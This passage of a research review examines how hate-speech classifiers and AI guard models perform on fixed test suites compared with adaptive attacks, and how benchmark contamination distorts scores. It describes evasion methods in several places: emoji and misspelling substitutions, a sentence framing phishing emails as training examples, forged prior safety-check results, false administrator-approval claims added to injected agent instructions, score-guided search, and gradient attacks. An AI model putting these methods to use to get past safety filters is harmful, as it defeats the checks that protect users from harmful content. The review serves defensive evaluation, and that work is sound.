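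| Double swap | To replace two of these at once | 288 |
| Append | To make a neutral sentence about a group hateful | 288 |
| Positive confounder | To add a cheerful symbol to openly hateful text | 440 |
| Emoji leetspeak | To replace letters inside a word | 430 |

The suite also contains 1,804 variants of these cases. Some replace the target with something unprotected, such as a profession or an animal, and others make the hostile part of the sentence friendly. A third group removes the emoji or replaces it with words. Three annotators checked every label, and the researchers replaced 119 cases that were ambiguous or unrealistic.

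R5-T was right on 77.9% of the suite. It classified 93.4% of the variants without emoji correctly but only 71.7% of the original cases, so the emoji accounted for much of the difficulty. Its accuracy on the identity swap was 33%. R5-T did well when an emoji replaced only the verb, but when emoji replaced both the group and another part of the sentence, its accuracy fell to 3% and Perspective's was 0%. Both classifiers could recognise the equivalent sentences in words, so a developer who tested only plain text would have missed the problem.

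The variants also show that a classifier can do well on a test's hateful cases without having the ability the test is meant to check. Perspective caught 93% of openly hateful sentences that ended with a cheerful emoji, but when the words before the emoji praised the group, it labelled only 44% correctly. On the verb swap test, it scored 94% on the threats and 20% on the friendly versions. Kirk's team concludes that the classifiers were reacting to the name of the group and ignoring what the emoji meant.

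Ten annotators, none of whom had checked the suite, then spent a week attacking R5-T with entries that each had to contain at least one emoji. More than 60% of their original entries fooled the model, a higher rate than Vidgen's annotators had achieved against M1, even though R5-T scored 95.6% on HateCheck and M1 scored 60%. The comparison is rough, because Kirk's annotators concentrated on one known gap and their success rate leaves out contrast cases.

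The researchers retrained the model on the new entries, then repeated the attack in each of the next two weeks and retrained the model after each round. They did not run another attack on the final model, R8-T. The fourth column of the table below shows accuracy on held-out emoji entries from the three rounds.

| Model | HateCheck | HatemojiCheck | Kept-back emoji attacks | Share of new entries that fooled it |
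|---|---|---|---|---|
| R5-T | 95.6% | 77.9% | 58.5% | More than 60% |
| R6-T | 96.1% | 87.9% | 75.7% | 24 points lower than R5-T |
| R7-T | 95.5% | 86.7% | 75.9% | 1 point lower than R6-T |
| R8-T | 96.6% | 87.1% | 74.4% | Not attacked |

Scores on HatemojiCheck closely tracked the change in resistance. They rose by ten points after one round of retraining, when the error rate on new entries also fell sharply, and then both levelled off. HateCheck scores hardly changed throughout and were nearly the same for R5-T and R6-T, although R6-T was far harder to fool with emoji. Functional scores can therefore track resistance to a type of attack if the suite covers that type, but can otherwise miss a large change.

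Retraining on only about 2,000 entries produced most of the gain, which is encouraging for developers who find a specific weakness. But more than a third of the new entries still fooled R6-T, even though it classified 88% of HatemojiCheck correctly.

In the first week, many annotators replaced the names of groups with emoji, the same trick that R5-T had failed on in the functional suite. By the third week, the model had learned to handle these swaps, and the annotators had moved on to irony, satire and mockery. Entries that expressed hate implicitly rose from 74 in the first week to 275 in the third. HatemojiCheck has no test for irony, so its score could stay the same whether or not this new approach worked.

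The low score on identity swaps in effect predicted how people would beat R5-T. The researchers finished writing the suite a few days before the attacks began, so they didn't derive that test from the annotators' successes. But the same team designed the suite and trained the annotators on real examples of emoji hate, which may have pointed both groups towards the same weaknesses.

Even a fairly good score didn't rule out successful attacks. R5-T caught 85% of the hateful test cases in which emoji replaced letters, yet the annotators also fooled it in the first week by replacing letters in slurs. They needed to find only some variations that the model missed, and it had missed 15% of the test cases.

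### Do better scores go with more resistance in general?

Both studies followed one family of models through repeated retraining, and their research teams overlapped. To find out whether functional scores predict resistance to attack more generally, researchers would need to run the same suite on many classifiers from different developers, then give equally skilled attackers the same amount of time against each. No published study appears to have done this on a substantial number of moderation classifiers.

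The nearest substitute is a comparison of eight models by Kirk and colleagues. Four of the models were not trained on the attacks collected in Kirk's or Vidgen's study. The table shows those four models' accuracy on HateCheck and on the text attacks from Vidgen's four rounds.

| Model | HateCheck | Text attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective, "identity attack" score | 76.5% | 67.9% |
| Perspective, "toxicity" score | 72.0% | 60.2% |
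| BERT, Davidson data | 63.2% | 58.9% |
| BERT, Founta data | 60.2% | 56.2% |
| R5-T to R8-T | 95.5% to 96.6% | 82.3% to 82.8% |

The correlation across all eight models is 0.99, but this isn't strong evidence that HateCheck predicts resistance, because the models fall into two clusters. R5-T to R8-T are successive versions of one classifier, and all of them had trained on other entries from the same four rounds, so they were bound to do well on these attacks.

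The first four rows are more informative. These models rank in the same order on both measures, as we would expect if HateCheck measured something relevant to resistance. But four models would fall in the same order by chance one time in 24, and two of the four are different scores from the same service. The relationship disappears on emoji attacks, where all four were right between 48.9% and 52.3% of the time, about as often as a coin toss.

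The comparison also uses a fixed set of attacks that annotators wrote against other models, so Perspective's 67.9% probably overstates how well it would have done against people who adapted their attacks to its answers.

In *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly attacked Perspective, a moderation service from OpenAI, and an open classifier called TweetHate. These three had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.86 on hateful and harmless texts written by language models. The researchers took 120 hateful texts that all three had caught and used software to alter them step by step, using each classifier's score to decide what to change next. Between 73% and 97.5% of the altered texts evaded detection, depending on the method and the classifier.

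One of their methods changes only the spelling of words, so its results can be roughly compared with those of HateCheck's spelling tests. In December 2020, Perspective caught between 68% and 89% of the hateful sentences in those tests. Software with access to Perspective's score, which it used to choose which words to misspell, got 78% of its texts past Perspective, with an average of 126 queries per text. The two experiments used different texts and thresholds, and Perspective may have changed between them. Even so, the difference is large and in the direction we would expect when an attacker can choose misspellings after seeing the classifier's score.

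Shen and colleagues also tested a classifier trained on Vidgen's data, and it was among the best three of eight on unaltered text. They didn't attack it, so their results don't show whether training on human attacks also helps against automated ones.

Becker, Jongen and colleagues repeated the attacks in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (September 2026) and found that the original success rates were somewhat too high. Six of the 120 texts had already scored below the threshold used in the attack on OpenAI's service, so they counted as successes before the software had changed anything. On a new random sample, success rates against OpenAI's service and TweetHate were about six percentage points lower on average. A successful attack must also leave the text hateful, but four of the ten paraphrased texts that Becker and colleagues read from the attack on Perspective no longer expressed hate.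 Most attacks still worked, and OpenAI's newer moderation model was only slightly more robust than the one it replaced.

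## Do the safety filters around AI models show the same gap between fixed tests and attacks?

Guard models often do worse under attack than on ordinary tests, but the size of the gap varies widely between guards and tasks. Some of the largest drops in studies from 2025 and 2026 occurred when the guards were tested on a kind of harm that their categories didn't cover, without any disguise or trick.

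### How the task differs from detecting hate speech

HateCheck consists of short sentences, but a guard may have to read a long conversation, an email, or the output of a tool used by an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by running commands, sending messages and so on). A guard also checks for many kinds of harm at once. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes guards that return both a verdict and a risk category, such as violent crime, and let operators adapt the list of categories.

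That list of categories is a written policy, and a guard can score badly on a test that follows a different policy. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, ran Meta's Llama Guard 2 on a dataset of online comments. It caught about 6.5% of the toxic ones, because its categories don't include ordinary rudeness.

The attackers' goals also differ. People who post hate speech want an audience, so their disguises have to stay legible, whereas people who attack a guard want help from the AI model behind it, which can read encoded text that few humans could. An attack therefore does harm only if the model then gives harmful help, which a study can't measure if it records only the guard's verdict. Sometimes the attacker isn't the user, as in an indirect prompt injection, where someone hides an instruction in a web page or email and hopes that an agent will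 read and follow it.

### Harm that the guard wasn't built for

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on two small sets of agent actions. The first had 60 labelled tool calls, some of which broke rules, such as those on private data or payments. Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of the violations and wrongly blocked 9% of the permitted calls. The second set came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, and had 97 ordinary user requests and 35 instructions that an attacker would try to inject. It flagged 54% of the attacker's instructions and 10% of the users' requests. With only 35 attacker instructions, the 95% confidence interval for the 54% figure runs from about 38% to 70%, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

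Nobody had reworded the 35 instructions to get them past Llama Guard 3. Ray's explanation is that a list of harmful kinds of content covers only part of what an agent shouldn't do. For example, forwarding a file is harmless if the user asked for it but harmful if the instruction came from a stranger's email. Llama Guard 3 saw the instructions without their source.

Giving a guard context, such as the source of an instruction, helps only if the guard can use it, as another of Ray's experiments shows. The experiment used 123 pairs of identical tool calls, with the instruction coming from the user in one version and from untrusted tool output in the other. A general-purpose language model with 7 billion parameters gave the second, unauthorised version a higher risk score in 116 pairs. A 3-billion-parameter model did so in only 15 pairs and scored the rest as ties, and the smallest model scored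 all 123 as ties.

In *Same Attack, Different Judge*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an even lower detection rate when the instruction sat inside a longer text. They took 100 tool results with an injected instruction from the benchmark InjecAgent and made a control version of each by replacing the instruction with harmless filler. Llama Guard 3 flagged 30% of the injected versions and 9% of the controls. Five general-purpose language models flagged 95% to 98% of the injected versions and none of the controls, but they were asked directly whether the text contained an instruction meant to change the assistant's behaviour. Llama Guard 3 applied its own categories, which don't include such instructions.

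A guard can miss even the kind of harm it was designed to detect. Meta built Prompt Guard 2 to detect injections and jailbreaks (attempts to get an AI model to break its rules). At the study's standard threshold of 0.5, it would have flagged none of the 100 injections, and its median score for them was 0.002. After Li and colleagues lowered the threshold, the larger version flagged 64% of injections and 5% of controls, and the smaller version flagged 11% and 4%.

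Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHazard*, tested four guards on 2,653 harmful tasks for agents that control a computer, such as stealing passwords or installing a back door. Each task consists of steps that look like routine work, for instance debugging. The guards read only the task descriptions. They flagged 0.9% to 4.1% of tasks when shown the first step, 10% to 22% when shown the first three steps, and 15% to 27% when shown the whole task. Llama Guard 3 had the highest rate each time. The other three guards were versions of Qwen3Guard, and the version with 0.6 billion parameters did about as well on whole tasks as the one with 8 billion. Feng and colleagues take this to suggest that training data limits these guards more than size does.

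The first-step figures are less alarming than they look because the researchers designed the steps to appear harmless. A guard that flagged many of them would probably also block a lot of ordinary programming. The whole-task figures are more worrying because several agents carried out the tasks. In the worst combination in the main results, a model judging the agent's actions found harmful behaviour in 82.9% of tasks.

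The table collects the results for Llama Guard 3.

| Test | Harmful cases | Share flagged | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls that break a rule (Ray) | Some of 60 | 85% | 9% |
| Attackers' instructions, shown alone (Ray) | 35 | 54% | 10% |
| Phishing emails (Li and colleagues) | 100 | 52% | 10% |
| Instructions inside tool results (Li and colleagues) | 100 | 30% | 9% |
| Harmful tasks split into steps (Feng and colleagues) | 2,653 | 27% | Not reported |

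The first four rows have nearly the same false positive rate, so a stricter or looser threshold doesn't explain the differences between them. The last row has no false positive rate, which makes it harder to interpret. It also mixes two causes of failure, because its tasks involve unfamiliar kinds of harm and most also hide their purpose. None of the five rows involves an adaptive attack, in which someone changes the input after seeing the guard's answer.

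### Public collections of attacks

Inputs written as attacks aren't always harder for a guard to classify than ordinary ones. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) reports the F1 scores of four unnamed guards on eight public benchmarks, including WildJailbreak, which contains prompts that disguise a harmful request, and ToxicChat, which contains real users' messages to a chatbot.

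| Guard | WildJailbreak | ToxicChat | Mean of the seven benchmarks other than WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 66.1 | 52.9 | 79.7 |
| B | 58.3 | 66.4 | 73.3 |
| C | 96.9 | 71.8 | 82.6 |
| D | 96.4 | 78.9 | 89.4 |

Guards A and B did much worse on WildJailbreak than on the other benchmarks, while C and D did better, possibly because their developers had trained them on similar jailbreaks, which are public. Three of the four guards scored lower on ToxicChat than on the collection of attacks. The scores show that a guard can learn to recognise a known style of attack, but they give little evidence of how well it would handle attacks written specifically to get past it.

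### The same inputs with and without an attack

To isolate the effect of an attack, researchers have to give a guard the same harmful inputs twice, once plain and once altered. Li and colleagues did this with Llama Guard 3, the two versions of Prompt Guard 2, five general-purpose language models, and JEV, a commercial classifier from TypeSafe AI. The developer defines a set of questions for JEV, such as whether a message is a jailbreak attempt, and JEV returns a probability for each possible answer rather than writing text.

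Each condition had 100 cases, and the attack success rates count only the harmful cases that a system had flagged in plain form. Llama Guard 3 had the highest rate in the study, 62% on phishing emails. It flagged 52 of 100 emails in plain form, but only about 20 of those 52 after the researchers added a sentence presenting the email as a training example. Because the rate is based on only 52 emails, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 48% to 74%.

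The same kind of sentence had no effect on JEV, and the language models let through between 0% and 28% of the emails they had flagged. On the injection task, it raised the share of injections that Prompt Guard 2 flagged from 66% to 100%. Li and colleagues suggest that a model trained to spot injections treats any remark about the input as a sign of an injection.

The next table covers the six systems tested on both phishing detection and ordinary input moderation. The moderation test used 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench. The attack on moderation added a sentence asking only for a general explanation of why someone might do such a thing. The attack on phishing detection added forged results from earlier safety checks.

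| System | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | Attack success, moderation | Phishing emails flagged | Attack success, phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 79% | 27% | 9% | 62% | 29% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 56% | 64% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 54% | 61% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 25% | 79% | 8–11% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 28% | 77% | 8–11% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 15% | 81% | 8–11% |

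JEV and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged the same share of plain harmful requests, but when one sentence was added, Astra missed 56% of the requests it had flagged before, while JEV missed only 9%. Testing on the plain requests alone would not have revealed this difference. However, JEV also flagged 27% of harmless requests, the highest share among the six systems.

The 56% may also overstate the problem. Asking why people commit a crime is less dangerous than asking how, so a guard model that lets the first question through may be correct. Li and colleagues didn't record how an AI model would have answered, so they can't tell how many of the questions that got through would have led to harm. Attacks on hate speech classifiers raise a similar labeling problem, because an edit that evades detection can also remove the hate.

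JEV's advantage didn't carry over to phishing. On input moderation, none of eight forgeries got a harmful request past it, but similar forgeries got through up to 29% of the phishing emails it had flagged, about as many as for the two OpenAI models. The researchers think JEV does best when there is a clear rule to check, whereas judging phishing means weighing the sender, links and tone together. They tested only one task like this, with English emails from a single collection, so their explanation is still a plausible guess.

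Many of the other attacks had little effect. Telling the system to ignore its instructions, or claiming a respectable purpose for a harmful request, got at most 6% of flagged requests past any of the six filters. Padding requests with thousands of words of harmless text got at most 5% through, although Li and colleagues consider that experiment inconclusive because they misjudged which requests were close to the threshold.

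Success rates this low may not be due to the attack. When the researchers sent the same plain requests again, the language models changed their verdicts on 5% to 9% of them. JEV did so on 1%, and Llama Guard 3 never changed its verdict on a phishing email. A 5% attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that an attack works against a language model, but stronger evidence that it works against JEV.

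A fault in the test can also look like a difference between guards. In a first trial with requests translated into Chinese, attacks succeeded on 8% of the requests JEV had flagged and on 23% to 38% of those the language models had flagged. The researchers then found that their translation model had silently refused 43% of the requests. With all 100 requests translated, the success rate was between 8% and 14% for every system.

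Ray also compared the same inputs with and without an attack, using eleven general-purpose language models as guards. The attack added a short false claim of an administrator's approval to all 35 injected instructions from AgentDojo. For eight of the eleven models, the share of missed instructions rose by 20 to 60 percentage points. Amazon's Nova Pro, which had one of the best detection rates before the attack, went from missing 11% to missing 71%. For the other three models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and two of them, both versions of Claude, missed fewer instructions than before.

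### Attackers who can try again

All these attacks used wording chosen in advance. Li and colleagues also ran an adaptive search, in which software added phrases from a pool of nine, one at a time, and kept those that moved the verdict towards a pass. The search started from the 50 flagged requests closest to the threshold and could make up to eight queries for each. It got 5 of the 50 past JEV and 11 past GPT-6 Astra, a difference that could be due to chance. When the software received only the verdict, it got 4 past JEV and 14 past GPT-6 Astra, so hiding the probabilities didn't protect either system.

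The search did worse against Astra than the best fixed sentence had, which is better evidence of the search's limits than of Astra's robustness. The search used only nine phrases and eight queries, and most of the phrases came from attacks on language models, so they may have suited JEV badly. The search against JEV took about 200 seconds and cost $0.05. An attacker could spend thousands of times as much, so these rates are better read as a minimum. The search didn't include Llama Guard 3 or Prompt Guard 2.

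A guard can also achieve a low attack success rate by blocking nearly everything. Ray used language models to guard a working agent's tool calls and ran 949 episodes under each condition, with a fixed injection attack. Without a guard, the attack succeeded in 4.7% of episodes. One guard reduced this to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of all tool calls, and the share of tasks that the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A second guard blocked only 12% of calls, and its effect on attacks was too small to rule out chance. In a smaller rerun of 389 paired episodes, the stricter guard prevented 34 attacks. Five others succeeded only when it was present, because the agent changed course after a blocked action, an effect that testing a guard on isolated inputs can't reveal.

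### Attacks with full access to the guard

Anyone can download Llama Guard 2 and study its internal calculations. Furniturewala and Zubiaga used this access to attack it on 2,000 statements from ToxiGen, the dataset of mostly machine-written texts about minorities, and reported that the attack succeeded on 1,609 (80%).

Before a language model processes a text, it converts each word or part of a word into a list of numbers called an embedding. The attack that got past Llama Guard 2 four times out of five changed these numbers directly, using the model's gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. In their attacks on two smaller models, BERT and RoBERTa, the researchers then converted the altered embeddings back into the nearest real words. Their description of the Llama Guard 2 attack doesn't mention this step, so some or all of the successful inputs may not correspond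 to any text, and the success rate doesn't show how often a user could get past the filter by typing something.

The 1,609 reported successes also seem to include statements that Llama Guard 2 misclassified before the attack. Its accuracy on unaltered ToxiGen statements was about 69%, which would be roughly 1,380 of 2,000, so there were more reported successes than correct verdicts to change. If every original mistake counted as a success, the attack changed about 72% of the correct verdicts. The sample was stratified, so it presumably included harmless statements that the attack caused Llama Guard 2 to flag. Attackers can cause such false positives deliberately. Shi and colleagues did so with success rates of 78% to 84% against four guards for images and text, again with full access to the models.

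Most attackers don't have full access to the guard they face, because many companies keep theirs private. But they can develop an attack on a public model and hope it also works on the private one. Furniturewala and Zubiaga tested whether attacks carry over between models by giving Llama Guard 2 the altered texts that had fooled BERT and RoBERTa. Only 8% to 15% of the ToxiGen texts and 2% to 3% of the online comments also fooled Llama Guard 2.

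Those averages include harmless texts, so they understate how well attacks transfer for someone trying to evade a guard. For toxic ToxiGen statements alone, the transfer rate was 31% for attacks built on RoBERTa and 42% for those built on BERT. These attacks consisted of real words, and writing them required no access to Llama Guard 2.

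## What happens when developers train on the tests or on the attacks?

When a test or an attacker exposes a weakness, developers can train the classifier on the cases it got wrong. The classifier will then usually get those cases right, but what it learned may not carry over to other cases. In one experiment, classifiers trained on HateCheck became much better at HateCheck but worse at recognising hate in real tweets. Training on attacks has worked better, although it protects mainly against attacks like those in the training data.

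### Training a classifier on HateCheck

In *Checking HATECHECK*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) used the HateCheck test suite as training data to see what a classifier would learn from it. They trained some copies of BERT on Davidson's or Founta's tweets, some on HateCheck, and some on the tweets and then HateCheck.

HateCheck groups its 29 functionalities into 11 classes, such as negation, counter speech and altered spelling. The researchers held out one functionality, target group or class at a time, trained the classifier on half of the remaining cases, and tested it on the held-out cases. The table compares classifiers trained on tweets and then on HateCheck with classifiers trained only on tweets.

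| Test material | Training splits | Effect of adding HateCheck training |
|---|---|---|
| A random quarter of HateCheck | 1 | Accuracy much higher |
| A held-out target group | 7 | Accuracy higher |
| A held-out functionality | 29 | Accuracy higher, but by less than for groups |
| A held-out class | 11 | No significant change |
| Ordinary tweets | 1 | Macro F1 lower |

The improvement on the random quarter is weak evidence of better hate speech detection. Most templates have seven versions, one per group. If each version has an even chance of being in the training half, there is a 98% chance (1 − 0.5⁶) that at least one of the other six is in it, so the classifier has nearly always trained on the same sentence about another group. Copies of BERT that had never trained on tweets did about as well on this test as those that had, so a classifier can pass HateCheck without training on real posts.

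The same problem affects the held-out groups. If the researchers hold out every case about women, the classifier still trains on matching sentences about Muslims or immigrants. Better accuracy on a held-out group therefore shows that the classifier can handle a new group name in a sentence pattern it has trained on. This is useful, but it doesn't show that the classifier can recognise the particular abuse that a new group receives.

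The gain on held-out functionalities looks more impressive because no template belongs to two functionalities, but related functionalities stay in the training data. When the researchers held out the test for missing letters, for example, the classifier still trained on the other four spelling tests. In eight of the 11 classes, including spelling, every case has the same label, so a classifier can do well by learning that odd spelling means hate, without working out what the sentence says. Holding out a whole class removed this shortcut, and the gain disappeared. That fits the idea that the classifiers had learned patterns in the test suite, though they may also have learned real skills that only help with closely related cases.

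The clearest evidence that training on HateCheck can make classifiers worse comes from their results on tweets. Before the training, the classifiers had a macro F1 of 69.7 on Davidson's tweets and 71.7 on Founta's, and both scores fell significantly afterwards. Text with added spaces is always hateful in HateCheck, but one tweet with spaces between all the letters was a plea for a scholarship. The classifier gave a 98% probability that this tweet was harmless before training on HateCheck, and 1% afterwards.

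At least one change was encouraging. For a tweet calling men disgusting, the classifier's probability for the correct label, hateful, rose from 21% to 98%, even though men aren't among HateCheck's target groups. Luz de Araujo and Roth picked these examples from the tweets whose scores had changed the most, so the examples show that such changes can happen but not how often.

### Mixing the tests with ordinary data

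The damage to ordinary performance may come from training on the suite alone as the last step. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023) tested this in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* by comparing several ways of combining suite data with ordinary training data. They used BERT models and the CheckList suites for sentiment analysis, duplicate-question detection, and reading comprehension (finding the answer to a question in a passage). The table shows scores on ordinary held-out data.

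| Training | Sentiment, accuracy | Duplicate questions, accuracy | Reading, exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 91.7% | 91.3% | 84.6% |
| Ordinary data, then the suite | 82.3% | 89.4% | 3.8% |
| Ordinary data and the suite together | 91.3% | 91.9% | 85.5% |
| Ordinary data, then both together | 90.8% | 91.8% | 83.4% |

The reading model that finished its training on the suite passed nearly all of the suite's minimum functionality tests but could answer hardly any ordinary questions. This failure is partly due to the invariance tests, which check only that the answer doesn't change, so a model that always answers with the first word of the passage will pass them. Some of the models had learned to do this, or to give a full stop or an empty answer, and they did the same on ordinary questions.

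Mixing in ordinary data mostly prevented this, but it didn't make the models much better at abilities missing from their training. The researchers combined the suite score and the ordinary score using the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. For reading comprehension, mixed training raised the mean from 67.6 to 91.4 when the training data covered every functionality. The mean was 66.5 on held-out functionalities and 64.4 on held-out classes, both slightly below where the model had started. For sentiment analysis, it rose from 72.9 to 80.1 even on held-out classes.

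How well training on a test suite generalises therefore depends on the task. For hate speech, the only evidence is the earlier experiment, which didn't try mixed training. BERT is also small by current standards, and newer language models may generalise better from the same cases. Luz de Araujo and Roth advised against training on functional tests with the technology of the time.

### Why OpenAI's classifier flagged "all immigrants"

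OpenAI mixed HateCheck cases into a much larger training set, but they probably still caused an error. Its moderation classifier learned to flag the phrase "all immigrants" on its own, probably from 21 HateCheck examples, 17 of them hateful. Markov and colleagues didn't retrain the classifier without those examples to confirm the cause.

The team found the fault by having software delete words from each training example as long as the classifier's score stayed above 0.8. This shortened the examples from an average of 722 characters to 16, leaving the text the classifier was reacting to. In a sentence with a misspelt threat to kill all immigrants, the classifier should react to the threat as well as the group being threatened.

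HateCheck's contrast cases are meant to expose classifiers that rely on keywords, but they don't balance every phrase across hateful and harmless sentences. People who express hate often generalise about "all" members of a group, while harmless sentences seldom need the word. One exception is a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants will land you in jail. The imbalance does little harm in a test, where the tester only counts right and wrong answers, but a classifier trained on these cases can learn to associate "all" with hate. HateCheck uses mostly the same templates for every group, so if OpenAI trained on the whole suite, "all women" and "all Muslims" probably had a similar imbalance.

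To correct faults like these, OpenAI wrote templates such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the slot with a group of people or an object, such as a black blanket. The classifier had to learn that neither the insult nor the word "black" is hateful by itself. Adding the synthetic examples alone raised average precision for hateful content from 0.42 to 0.55, so most of the eventual rise to 0.84 came from labelled examples from OpenAI's own traffic.

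A developer who trains on HateCheck also can no longer use it as an independent test. Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective on several other public datasets but did not publish a HateCheck score. Such a score would have been hard to interpret.

### Training on attacks

Attacks are in some ways better training material than a functional suite, since they show where the classifier being trained fails. Vidgen's and Kirk's teams both found in their attack studies that retraining made classifiers harder to fool, but neither team measured how much longer an attacker needed. Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) measured this on a different task in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*.

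The team, most of whom worked at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, built a classifier to check the output of a program that continues stories and reject any continuation in which a character gets hurt. Contractors first attacked the classifier unaided, by writing injuries that it scored as safe. The team then used the language model GPT-3 to paraphrase these attacks. Later, contractors wrote more attacks with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements that would make the text score as safer. The team had people label all the results and trained the final classifier on them.

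| Average time to find a failure | Before training on attacks | After training on attacks |
|---|---|---|
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12–14) | 26 minutes (24–29) |
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16–24) | 44 minutes (31–67) |

The brackets give 95% confidence intervals. Training on attacks roughly doubled the time it took to beat the classifier, with or without the tool. But a contractor with the tool could still beat the final classifier in under half an hour.

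An ordinary test set would not have shown any of the improvement. Among 100,033 ordinary story snippets, 2,447 contained an injury, and the classifier missed two of these both before and after the training. Both versions were strict enough to flag about a quarter of the harmless snippets. That is tolerable in a story generator, which can write another sentence, but a social network couldn't delete a quarter of its users' harmless posts.

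Training on attacks didn't increase the rate of wrong flags, which was 25.5% before and 24.5% after. The mix of training data probably helped. Snippets from the attacks made up only about 11% of the final training set, and human labellers found no injury in roughly two-thirds of them. The classifier therefore saw many odd but harmless sentences and couldn't succeed by treating everything odd as an injury, a shortcut that training on HateCheck's spelling tests would encourage.

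### Why the protection may not extend to new attacks

Suppose attackers get past a hate speech classifier by putting spaces inside slurs, and the developer adds their posts to the training data. The classifier might learn to read the spaced-out letters as a word, or it might learn to treat the spacing itself as a sign of hate. Both rules fit the new examples, but only the first would help if attackers switched to full stops, and the second would also flag harmless posts with spaced-out letters, such as a plea for a scholarship. The classifier may not learn the more general rule unless the training data includes cases where the two rules give different answers.

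Ziegler's results also suggest that training on attacks fixed some weaknesses and left others unchanged. Attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on the earlier versions, so most of the remaining weaknesses had been there from the start and the contractors had not yet found them.

The contractors' times also depend on their habits. They tended to submit borderline cases, such as a story that only implies an earlier death, especially against the later classifiers. When the researchers themselves attacked the classifiers with the same tool but different strategies, they found worse failures, with direct descriptions of injury. The doubling therefore measures resistance to people who search as the contractors did. Similarly, Kirk's annotators fooled a classifier trained on four rounds of text attacks by switching to emoji.

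### How public tests end up in training data

A developer can train on a public test without intending to. *SDEval* (2025) explains that companies collect much of their training text from the web, where the tests are published, and later train on labelled or machine-written examples that may resemble the tests. The *Data Contamination Report from the 2024 CONDA Shared Task* (2024) lists 432 reports of overlap between evaluation data and the training data of language models, 317 of them involving test sets. Outsiders often can't check for this overlap. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a study of language models trained to detect hate speech, notes that it is hard to establish how much test data a closed model was trained on when its training data is secret.

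Developers who check their own training data sometimes find substantial overlap with the benchmarks they test on. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports that 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a safety benchmark used to test the guard, overlapped with the guard's 464,092 training examples. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that 196 of 1,000 test prompts from BeaverTails, another safety benchmark, overlapped with a collection of safety training data, compared with 3 of 200 prompts from the unsafe half of XSTest.

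Overlap with the training data doesn't always raise a test score. When HiveTraceGuard-Pro's developers removed the 199 Aegis-2.0 prompts that exactly matched a training example, the F1 for unsafe prompts barely changed, from 0.8229 to 0.8230. This suggests that exact copies weren't inflating the score, but it is weaker evidence about partial matches, because about half of the overlapping prompts remained in the test.

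The same audit shows that translation can hide overlap. A Russian set of prompt injections had a 27.1% overlap with the training data, while its English translation had an overlap of 0.07%. The software compared sequences of three words, so it couldn't match a translated prompt to its original, but a guard that handles both languages might still benefit from training on the original.

### A test with new prompts

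Another way to look for contamination is to write new prompts and see whether scores drop. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* compares guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard, the best guard on the public prompts, had the largest drop in accuracy, at 57 points.

However, more than a third of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones. A guard that flags almost nothing is right about nearly all the harmless prompts, so it will score lower on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both. The last two columns below correct for this. They are estimates based on the paper's totals and assume that each guard treated the ten new harmless prompts like the other harmless ones.

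| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts flagged, public | Harmful prompts flagged, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard, 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84% | 38% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, 8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 83% | 44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2, 5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 50% | 49% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 22% | 19% |

Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop almost disappears because it missed most harmful prompts in both sets. The three guards with the highest public scores had real drops, which contamination could explain.

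The difference in style could also explain why guards do worse on the new prompts. Most public prompts ask openly for something harmful, while the new ones hide the purpose behind a business or research setting. In one, a supposed supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A guard that sees only this message could reasonably let it through. A more informative experiment would use new prompts in the same style as the old ones and include guards whose training ended before the old prompts became public. If only guards trained after that did worse on the new prompts, contamination would be the likely reason.

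### What can be done about it

Keeping the test cases private is the most common remedy but solves only part of the problem, according to *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026). The paper sorts contamination into five types by the remedy each one defeats. Two matter less for ordinary moderation classifiers, since they involve predicting events that have already happened or looking up answers during the test. The table applies the other three to moderation.

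| What the model saw in training | Example in moderation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The test cases, exact or reworded | HateCheck in OpenAI's training data | Keep the cases private and remove matches from the training data |
| The material behind the cases | Public forum posts that a tester turned into private cases | Check where the material came from |
| The pattern of the cases | The same template about another group | Alter the cases without changing their labels, or generate new ones |

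Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the alterations before the test and reporting scores on both the original and altered cases to find out whether a classifier has learned only the pattern. For a hate speech suite, the alterations could include new target groups, different insults and longer sentences. A much lower score on the altered cases would suggest that the original score overstated the classifier's ability.

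Developers can go further and hold out whole functionality classes, as Luz de Araujo and Roth did. For HateCheck, this takes 11 training runs, and the developer must be able to retrain the classifier. But it gives some idea of how the classifier will perform on abilities that nobody thought to list. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) similarly tests guard models on policies that differ from those in their training. Some of these policies ban financial or tax advice, which most safety categories allow.

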